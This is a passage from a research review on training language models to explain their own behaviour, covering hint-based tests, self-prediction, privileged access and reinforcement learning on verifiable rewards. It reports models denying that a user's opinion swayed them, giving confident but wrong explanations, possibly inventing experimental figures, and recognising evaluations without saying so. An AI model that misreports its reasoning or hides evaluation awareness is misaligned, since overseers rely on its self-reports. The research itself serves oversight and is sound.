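Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it's hard to tell how much the tool added. They recommend reporting what the transcript shows separately from what the tool adds, and treating causal claims based on a tool's output as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment supports them. They still consider the tools a valuable source of evidence about internal states.

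Researchers have also begun to establish known answers for the harder cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose marker serves as the known answer to whether it is aware of being evaluated. The study tests whether probes, activation oracles and a method that converts activations into words can recover this state from activations alone. Evaluation awareness is much closer to what auditors want to know about than a misread function is, and prompt edits alone couldn't establish whether it is present. But the known answer again comes from a specially prepared model, so a tool that passes could be detecting a trace of the preparation that an ordinary model wouldn't have.

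## Training models to explain themselves: from planted hints to everyday behaviour

The predictors in CHIVE's test had to work out from a transcript what had driven another model's behaviour. Researchers can also train a model to explain its own behaviour correctly. Most of this training has used planted hints, because researchers already know the correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models on CHIVE's natural behaviours, some to predict the effects of edits and others to write explanations. Their experiment therefore compares a checkable task with an open-ended one on the same behaviours.

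### The answer key in the hint setting

In the hint setting, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a line reading "Hint: A", then run the model again without it to see whether the cue changed the answer. If the answer stays the same, an explanation that attributes the answer to the cue is wrong, even though the model gave the answer the cue suggested.

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, which would cause errors in the answer key if ignored. Hase and Potts found that gpt-oss-120b gave different answers 4% of the time when asked the same question twice without a cue. To allow for this, Karvonen and colleagues sample ten replies with the cue and ten without, and apply the same 50-point and 15-point thresholds as in CHIVE.

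The key also covers only the final answer, but a cue can change how a model argues without changing its conclusion. Im and colleagues patched activations to remove part of the effect of a suggestion that a story's author was in the wrong. One model then became more likely to say that an author who received an apology felt guilt rather than suspicion. If the verdict stayed the same, the suggestion would count as having no influence in the hint setting.

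### Predicting the answer without the hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what sort of text activates a given direction inside the network, how the output would change if researchers copied in an activation from a different input, and how the answer to a question would change if they removed a hint.

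The hint questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model being trained had to say whether the target's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. The researchers chose questions so that removing the hint changed the target's answer in about half of the cases. Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right for 8.9% of the questions about itself, and it predicted a change 8.6% of the time. After training, it got both parts right for 83.4% of them.

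That is a big improvement, but the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions and had the same kind of hint. Training a model on its own past behaviour also changes the model. The labels describe how it behaved before training, so it might learn to describe answers it no longer gives. Li and colleagues accept this mismatch because they want to explain the original model, but it matters more for a model that is supposed to report on itself after training.

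### Explanations that keep up with the model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a trained model's explanations fit its old behaviour or its new one. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging that behaviour from changing:

$$\mathcal{L}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

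The first term rewards the model $M$ for giving the correct explanation $e$ when asked a question $q$, such as how its answer would change without the hint. The second term penalizes the model more as its answers to ordinary prompts $x$ move away from those of the original model $M_0$. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

The model's behaviour still drifted a little, so on some questions it needed a different explanation from the one in the training labels. In these cases, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints on MMLU, 82% for moral verdicts on stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for decisions to refuse requests from users in different roles. This is surprising, because no training label described the new behaviour. Without the penalty, the model drifted further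 and its explanations fitted the original model better.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain its answer by reusing the computation that produced it. To test this, they copied activations between prompts with the same hint and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Copies that changed the answer more also tended to change the explanation more, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

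The explanations also kept up when other training changed the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the model was trained on answers to invented nonsense questions while it was being trained to explain its MMLU answers. Its training included no explanations for the nonsense questions, but it correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers to them 90.5% of the time. Other experiments mixed in realistic training data, including warm, empathetic conversations that tend to make models more sycophantic, and the explanations again shifted with the behaviour. A developer might therefore not need to collect new labels every time a model changes.

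It isn't yet clear when this works. When the researchers put random errors in the labels, the effect disappeared once the proportion of correct labels fell to about 60%. But the effect persisted, with less accurate explanations, when they used labels from a Llama model that matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. More importantly, they trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and they leave open whether broader training would have the same result.

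### Training the reasoning itself

Hase and Potts train the model's chain of thought, rather than an after-the-fact explanation, so that a reader can tell from the reasoning whether the cue affected the answer. Another language model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts how the model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to be explicit about the cue, and training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely.

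In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b dismissed the matter as minor and didn't mention her opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, stated that it would adjust its response to match her view, and answered "No". The answer is just as sycophantic as before, because the method rewards the model for being open about the cue, not for resisting it.

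They scored the reasoning with a measure that combines the simulator's hit rate on real influences with its rate of false alarms:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{hit rate}\times(1-\text{false-alarm rate})}$$

A model whose reasoning always or never attributed its answer to the cue would score 0. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the hit rate from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. The skill also carried over between subjects. A smaller model trained on MMLU questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other question sets, including medical exams and personal dilemmas.

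However, the skill did not extend to every kind of cue. Some cues count against an answer, such as a mark showing that an option is incorrect. When the researchers trained Qwen3-235B on four of these, it learned the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions with the same four cues rose only from 53% to 57%. With ordinary cues, the score rose from 34% to 72%. So even among planted hints, success with one type of cue does not reliably predict success with another.

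### Why general questions were harder

The much smaller gain of 2 points came from a different set of questions. A language model wrote a variation on each benchmark question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts kept variations on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's answers improved as well, so the gain didn't come from better reasoning. This suggests that the answers had become more consistent. There was no gain on MMLU.

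Hase and Potts write that they see no transfer between hints and general questions. However, they trained separate models for each and do not report testing a hint-trained model on the general questions, so transfer remains untested.

Another of their experiments may explain why the general questions were harder to learn. They moved the cue out of the question the model answered and into the variation the simulator had to predict. The model had to say in advance how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. It could only guess which of the six cues to discuss, and when it guessed wrong, its reasoning didn't help the simulator. General questions can vary in far more than six ways, so a model may not know which of its reasons a reader will need, and the same difficulty applies to open-ended explanations.

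### Two ways to train on the same investigations

Karvonen and colleagues built both kinds of training from the same CHIVE investigations, using the measured results for one and the written accounts for the other. In both, the model sees a conversation in which it behaved oddly, followed by a new user question about that behaviour.

| | Predicting the effect of an edit | Writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
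| Question | Would this edit change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points? | Why did you do that? |
| Answer used in training | "Yes" or "No", from the measured results | A report on the behaviour, its causes and the experiments that support them |
| Examples for Qwen3-8B | 36,824 | 21,780 |
| Examples for Qwen3.5-397B | 40,368 | 33,922 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |

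The written reports are detailed. The one on Gemma's misread function, for example, gives the error rate, the causes, the edits that support them and the ideas the experiments ruled out. The researchers tried replacing the full report with a short paragraph, but neither version was consistently better.

Claude Opus investigated Qwen3-8B's behaviour, so the smaller model might have improved only because it learned from a much stronger one. A frontier developer would have no stronger model to use, so the researchers had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself.

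### How far prediction training carried over

Prediction training worked well on behaviours from investigations kept out of the training data. One test set came from WildChat, like the training data, and the other came from Petri, the automated auditor, which puts models in multi-turn scenarios designed to test their alignment. Both trained models did substantially better than their untrained versions on both sets. Their AUROC was always within 0.03 of the score for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training.

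The trained models' slight lead over Opus on CHIVE's unfiltered claims came mainly from behaviours with vague causes. On those behaviours alone, Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 to Opus's 0.822, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.852 to Opus's 0.811. A strong model can probably guess a clear cause by reading the conversation, so training may help more with behaviours whose causes are less obvious.

The researchers then tested the trained models in the hint setting, which had played no part in training. In one test, users asked for a verdict on a personal story and gave their own opinion. In the other, the prompt paired an MMLU question with one of Hase and Potts's cues. In every case the model had given the answer the cue suggested, and it had to say whether removing the cue would change that answer. Both trained models improved in accuracy and AUROC. Karvonen and colleagues know of no earlier training of this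 kind that carried over to a setting entirely absent from training.

This transfer runs from natural behaviour to planted hints, though. An assistant that learned on planted cases would need the reverse, and none of these papers reports training a model on hints and then testing it on natural behaviour. That direction could be harder, since in hint training it is always clear which part of the prompt might have influenced the answer. Karvonen and colleagues have released their test claims, so someone could use them to test a hint-trained model.

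### What the error rates show

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good yes/no answers. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the cue would change the answer. The first figure in each pair is for cases where it would, and the second is for cases where it wouldn't.

| Predictor | User's opinion: real / false | MMLU cue: real / false |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
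| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3-8B | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
| Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3.5-397B | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

The trained Qwen3.5-397B almost never reports an influence that wasn't there, but when a user's opinion has swayed its verdict, it denies this 89% of the time. Its AUROC is better than these answers suggest, so its probabilities contain information that its yes/no answers leave out. A developer could detect more of the real influences by treating a lower probability as a yes.

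But choosing that threshold requires cases with known answers, and the right threshold may differ between kinds of question. Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged only 9% of the opinions that made no difference, compared with 53% of the MMLU cues that made no difference. The share of warnings that are false could also be higher in practice than in the test, where half of the cases were real influences. If a cue had mattered in only 20 of 100 answers, then at the rates in the table Qwen3-8B would flag about 17 of those 20 and about 42 of the other 80, so roughly seven in ten of its warnings would be false.

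Part of Opus's advantage on MMLU may come from knowing the subjects tested. The cues pointed to a random option, which was sometimes the correct one. In those cases the model would often have chosen that option anyway, so a predictor that knows the subject can guess that the cue didn't matter. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably helped Opus. It wouldn't help with most natural behaviours, which have no correct option to compare with.

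### How the written explanations did

The researchers tested the models trained on written reports by asking them "why did you answer X?" in the same hint settings. A judge model checked whether each explanation cited the cue as the reason. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.64 that Opus scored when asked the same question about Qwen. Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

Before training, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason in 1% of cases. Afterwards, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The model had learned to cite the opinion, but not to distinguish the cases where it mattered. On the same test, Qwen3-8B trained on predictions had flagged 82% of real influences and only 9% of the rest. At least for the smaller model, learning to judge a proposed cause didn't come with learning to explain,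 although both kinds of training drew on the same investigations.

The difference is much less clear for Qwen3.5-397B. After explanation training, it attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 61% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 31% of those where it didn't. After prediction training, its threshold for answering yes was so high that it flagged only 11% of the real influences. Averaged over the two hint tests, explanations were right 68% of the time and yes/no predictions about 64%. A better threshold would raise the predictions' accuracy, so the comparison is slightly unfair to prediction training, but it does show that the larger model's explanations weren't simply worse. Most of the explanations' improvement came from the test with users' opinions. On MMLU, their accuracy rose only from about 68% to 71%.

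### Explanations that mislead a good reader

The hint test can show only whether an explanation mentions one known cue. To judge explanations of natural behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues used simulators, as Hase and Potts had done. A simulator read the conversation and the model's explanation, then predicted the effects of particular edits. An explanation that is right about what caused a behaviour should help a reader predict what would change it, so the researchers compared the simulator's scores with and without the explanation.

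The five simulators ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models did not improve the simulators' accuracy. After training, the explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models gave specific accounts of which edits would matter, but these were often wrong. They still helped weak simulators, perhaps because those simulators' own predictions were poor. Strong simulators could already predict fairly well from the conversation and did worse when they relied on the explanations.

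The people and systems that investigate important failures would be more like the strong simulators, so a detailed but wrong explanation from such an assistant could be worse for them than none. The result also shows that a simulator test depends heavily on which simulators are used. If Karvonen and colleagues had used only the weak ones, they would have concluded that explanation training worked.

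They contrast their result with a more positive one from Harry Mayne and colleagues, who found that models' explanations did help others predict the models' behaviour. The models in that study explained how they had classified items described by tables of features. Those explanations could only refer to a short list of known features, whereas an odd reply in an ordinary conversation can have almost any cause.

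### Why the explanations may have lagged

Karvonen and colleagues think that both tests may understate what the models learned from the written reports. The training conversations are long and have several plausible causes, while the hint prompts are short and have one obvious cue, so explanations that suit the conversations might not suit the hint prompts. In the simulator test, a largely correct explanation may not mention the particular edit that the simulator has to judge. Weak simulators may be unable to work out what the explanation implies for that edit, and strong ones already do so well that only a very good explanation can help.

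This could explain why the explanations didn't help the strong simulators, but not why the simulators' accuracy dropped. A correct but irrelevant explanation should leave a good reader's predictions about the same, so the drop is evidence that the explanations were often wrong.

The researchers also had a judge model decide directly whether each explanation was correct, but found this unreliable. Explanations often named something close to the true cause without matching it, and the untrained models tended to write longer explanations with more guesses, so they were more likely to mention the right cause. When the researchers kept only behaviours with one unmistakable trigger, such as a particular phrase, every model trained on explanations had become better at naming it. They treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training reports and the answers used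 for scoring.

The training data may also be part of the problem, since the written reports are less reliable than the measured yes/no labels. The reports also contain many experimental results, such as an error rate falling to 3% after an edit. The investigator got these figures by running experiments, but the trained model has to produce similar ones without running anything. Imitating the reports could therefore teach the model to invent precise results. This would be consistent with the confident errors in its explanations, but nobody has tested it, for example by training on reports with the figures removed.

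Prediction training also gives the model practice at rejecting causes, since half of its training claims are false. The reports include ideas that experiments ruled out, but the model learns to write those itself instead of judging what someone else suggests. This difference may be why Qwen3-8B named the cue as a cause so indiscriminately.

### Testing for privileged access

When a model predicts its own behaviour correctly, it might be using information about its internal state that an outside observer doesn't have, which is called privileged access. Or it might have learned general facts about how it tends to behave, which any other model could learn from the same examples. Success on a test doesn't show which explanation is right.

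The usual way to separate them is to train the target model and a different model on identical data about the target. If the target does better, it may have information that the other model lacks. The comparison should also be run with the roles swapped, because the target might otherwise do better simply by being the more capable model.

Results so far are split. Felix Binder and colleagues, who introduced this comparison in 2024, found that models could predict their own outputs better than other models could, but found no such advantage in the hint setting. Li and colleagues did find an advantage in the hint setting. After both models were trained on the same examples, Qwen3-8B answered both parts of the hint question correctly about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so about Qwen 58.1% of the time.

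Li and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B described directions inside its own network better than Qwen3-8B did. This makes it less likely that Qwen did better in the hint comparison only because it was the better learner. But two close relatives of the Llama model described its directions about as well as it did, so its advantage over Qwen on this task may come from similar internal representations rather than from anything only the target can access.

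Karvonen and colleagues ran the comparison on natural behaviour with almost the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and the same number about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile. Alternatively, both models may still have been learning how the target model generally behaves, which takes much longer with varied conversations than with a single type of hint, and an advantage in predicting oneself might appear only with more data.

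The difference between the tasks suggests another reason. A model can predict what it would answer without a hint by largely ignoring the hint and answering the question. Another model that tried this would get its own answer, which may well differ. No such method works for most of CHIVE's claims, which are about how often a behaviour would appear across many long replies. Guo and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, because the trained model could usually predict how its answers to new nonsense questions would change, even though those answers were close to random. But the idea doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage with hints.

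Another result is consistent with the model having no privileged access when it predicts its natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty like the one Guo and colleagues had used. The penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions. If the model had been relying on its own internal state, keeping that state close to the one the labels described might have helped. Developers could still use the penalty to add this training at the end with almost no change to how the finished model behaves.

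Whether models have privileged access affects which model should do the explaining. If they don't, a developer has no reason to make the target explain itself, and could train its most capable model as an interpretability assistant for all the others. Such an assistant could draw on general patterns in how models tend to behave, which would help in cases like the misread function. It would be much less useful for finding out whether a model had recognised a test without saying so, because two models could write the same reply even if only one had recognised the test.

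## Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards: how far the gains spread

Karvonen and colleagues taught models about their own behaviour by having them imitate known answers. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead learns from its own answers after a program has checked them. A developer could use RLVR for any checkable question about a model, such as whether renaming a parameter would stop the model from making a mistake. It is less clear whether this would also improve explanations that no program can check. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where researchers train a model on one kind of problem and test it on others.

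### One update, step by step

Each training question comes with a verifier, a program that gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. In the basic loop, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model produces several answers to a question, the verifier scores them, and the scores determine how to adjust the model's weights. Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. A popular algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group, using a formula that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

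$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage $A_i$ of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets -0.25 / 0.433, or about -0.58. The update makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep a single update from going too far, training usually maximises a capped version of this for each token:

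$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer by more than 20% brings no further benefit.

If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all eight had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

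The reward depends only on the final answer, sometimes with a small bonus for the right format. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning before a correct answer as much as the answer itself, whether or not the reasoning is valid. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that RLVR-trained models had solved. For 2 of 25 problems in one maths set and 2 of 6 in a harder set, no correct answer had valid reasoning behind it.

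An assistant trained this way could have the same problem. If asked whether renaming the parameters would stop Gemma's mistake about the random-number function, it would get full reward for answering "yes" even if it reasoned that any edit to the code would have worked. That reasoning would give wrong answers to other questions, so RLVR puts some indirect pressure on the reasoning. But it puts none on an explanation that the assistant writes separately and no one scores.

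### From mathematics to other checkable work

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that were strong at maths and found that most had not improved much elsewhere. They then ran a controlled comparison of two ways to train Qwen3-14B-Base on maths alone, imitating worked solutions from a larger Qwen model (supervised fine-tuning) and using RLVR on the same problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on the first group's maths data and added Gemma-3-12B. All the tests in the table have checkable answers.

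| Study and model | Test | Before | Supervised | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| The same | Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| The same | Conversation, common sense, instructions and factual errors | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
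| The same | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| The same | Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| The same | Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| The same | Planning (ACPBench) | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| The same | Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

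RLVR on mathematics clearly helped with other subjects in the first study, but the averages probably overstate the effect. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for RLVR on the second group, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. More importantly, they measured the original Qwen model at 10.7 on the planning test, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured it at 54.3. The model was the same, so the difference must come from how the two teams ran the test, perhaps from how they prompted the model or extracted its answers. Much of the apparent gain in planning could therefore come from the model learning to answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, RLVR raised the average by about 9.5 points and supervised fine-tuning by about 1.

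The same problem affects the researchers' transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on a group of tests by the average relative gain on mathematics:

$$\text{TI}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R=\text{average of }\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{score before}}$$

The RLVR model's index was +79.6 for the second group of tests and +29.3 for the third. The index divides improvements by the earlier score, so those from a very low start look very large. In each group, a single test with a low starting score accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total gain.

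Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that success at the training task poorly predicted performance on other tasks. After RLVR on mathematics, Qwen got better at programming and planning but worse at following instructions, spotting false statements and using tools. Gemma got better at using tools but worse at planning. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding further but reduced its instruction-following score to 56.7.

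In both studies, supervised fine-tuning usually did more damage outside mathematics than RLVR did. RLVR trains a model on answers it already tends to give, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's writing, and Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's word probabilities much more than RLVR did. Both supervised models scored 0.0 on a science test on which the originals had scored 42.2 and 36.7, which suggests that they had stopped giving answers the test could score. Some of the losses are therefore probably not lost knowledge. In the later study, the Qwen model trained to imitate a stronger one did far better at mathematics than the one trained with RLVR.

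How far the gains spread also depends on the subject being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled 92,000 checkable problems from six domains and used RLVR to train Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Mathematics, code and science improved when the model trained on other domains. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program would do mostly improved only when the model trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that the models' original training already included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so even training on unrelated problems can bring that knowledge out. They didn't compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning.

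The gap can be large. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives where from a list of clues, their 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 39.4, while three models of the same size trained on narrower data, mostly mathematics and science, scored 1.0 or less. Training on harder maths problems raised the score on competition mathematics from 15.8 to 21.7 but reduced the score on a basic programming test from 82.3 to 73.1.

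Transfer to closely related work looks more reliable. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports gains of 4.7 to 20.0 points on six benchmarks after training on 1,700 coding tasks. On the tasks it could newly solve, the model had begun to write tests from the requirements instead of from its own code, and to work out a reliable reference answer when none was supplied. An auditor needs similar habits. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) finds that practice at producing counterexamples improved scores on four standard reasoning benchmarks, and attributes the improvement to the reinforcement stage, not to the imitation stage before it.

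### From checkable to open-ended questions

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR also improves open-ended conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, separately varying the prompts and the source of the reward, which was either a verifier or a reward model that rates the whole reply. They measured mathematics with MATH500, and conversation with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares the trained model's replies with another model's.

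| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating maths solutions | 65.8 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Imitating conversations | 46.2 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| Maths problems, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RLVR on mathematics improved conversation by about 45% as much as direct training did when measured on AlpacaEval, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. Some of this gain may have come from the model just learning to answer the user properly, since it had no earlier training as an assistant. Another group trained a model on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, but it scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, so more checkable practice didn't close the gap with direct training.

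Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model. A different judge gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order, with 8.9 on AlpacaEval for the maths-trained model and 21.9 for the chat-trained one. The difference also remained on Arena-Hard after adjusting for length and formatting.

These tests measure which reply a judge prefers, not whether the reply is true. The chat-trained model's advantage is therefore weak evidence that rewarding preferred replies would improve answers to "why did the model do that?", where the main danger is a persuasive wrong answer.

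The chat-trained model also did almost as well on MATH500 as the maths-trained one, although its reward model had no reference answers. A thousand chat prompts were enough to raise the score to 76.4. Better formatting explains little of the gain, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%. The model probably already had most of the mathematical ability it needed, since training on chat helped about as much as training on maths.

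### New skill or better use of an old one

Yue, Chen and colleagues argue that this is generally what RLVR does: it makes a model better at finding solutions that it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. Their evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[1-(1-p_x)^k\big]$$

Here $p_x$ is the chance that one attempt at problem $x$ succeeds. In an invented example, a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

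Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, code and problems with images, RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The original models could solve nearly every problem that the trained ones could, and they also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts.

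Later results are more mixed. On zebra puzzles, Cheng, Hao and colleagues' training increased pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, even when k was large. On competition mathematics, their smaller model fell behind its pre-training-run version at 64 attempts, but the larger one never did. The results also changed with how randomly the model chose its words, so Cheng, Hao and colleagues warn against treating pass@k as a fixed limit on ability. Mingjie Liu and colleagues report that much longer training can broaden the range of problems a model solves.

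Cheng, Huang and colleagues saw both outcomes in the same Qwen model. With 1,024 attempts, RLVR on mathematics reduced its AIME 2024 score from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, the score rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% when training included code.

They explain both outcomes with a simplified model in which the system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training problem $x$, the probability of using strategy $z$ on a new problem $x'$ after training is:

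$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x)}{\pi_0(z\mid x)}\right]^{c}$$

$\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training, and $c$ measures how much the two problems have in common. Suppose training raises one of two strategies from 20% to 80% on the training problem. If $c$ is 0.5 and the new problem also started at 20%, that strategy rises to 50% there. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the strategy suits the new problem. A rare strategy that becomes common can look like a new skill, even though the model had it before training.

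The theory assumes a far simpler system than a real language model, but some evidence from transcripts fits it. Across 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 samples from the original model. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model uses 2% of the time has about a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

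### Combining skills

The best argument that RL teaches new skills comes from problems that require a model to combine skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable parts lets a model build chains of reasoning it couldn't produce before. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a model on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. It could then solve larger puzzles and ones whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure, though it remained weak on some structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems after practice on two-part problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR.

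Training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models until they did well on two separate maths skills, but the models usually failed on problems that needed both, and scored close to zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RLVR extended a model's ability to chain problems together only if earlier supervised training had included some chained examples. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

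If RLVR mostly sharpens existing skill, it should help an interpretability assistant with explanations that the assistant already gets right occasionally. That might be enough for many behaviours, if Karvonen and colleagues are right that a frontier model can eventually guess most causes. RLVR would not help with a cause that the assistant never thinks of. For that, the assistant would need examples from a stronger model or from real experiments.

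If RLVR can teach a model to combine skills, the choice of training tasks matters more. Explaining a behaviour requires proposing causes, judging them and working out how they fit together. Practice at judging causes might not improve the other two skills, as seems to have happened with the small Qwen model that learned to predict the effect of a hint but not to explain its answer. A task that rewards only the final result of a whole investigation would be closer to the skill a developer wants.

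### Rewards graded by a rubric

One way to extend reinforcement learning to uncheckable answers is to break the judgment of whether an answer is good into smaller questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues have a language model write a rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. Each rubric item has a weight and falls into one of four categories: essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls. The reward comes from grading new answers against these items.

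For the function Gemma misread, a rubric might treat identifying the two parameter names as the cause as essential, mentioning the effect of renaming them as important, and blaming the rest of the script as a pitfall. This is more specific than asking a judge whether the explanation sounds right. A rubric can also cover reasoning that an ordinary verifier ignores. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise invalid steps in mathematics, and a study in which combining verifiers with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

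But if the investigation behind the reference answer got the cause wrong, training on the rubric would reward the assistant for repeating the mistake. An assistant could also satisfy many items by listing every plausible cause, unless the rubric penalised wrong ones. And a grader that reads only the text can't check whether a result such as "renaming the parameters reduced the error to 3%" is real or invented.

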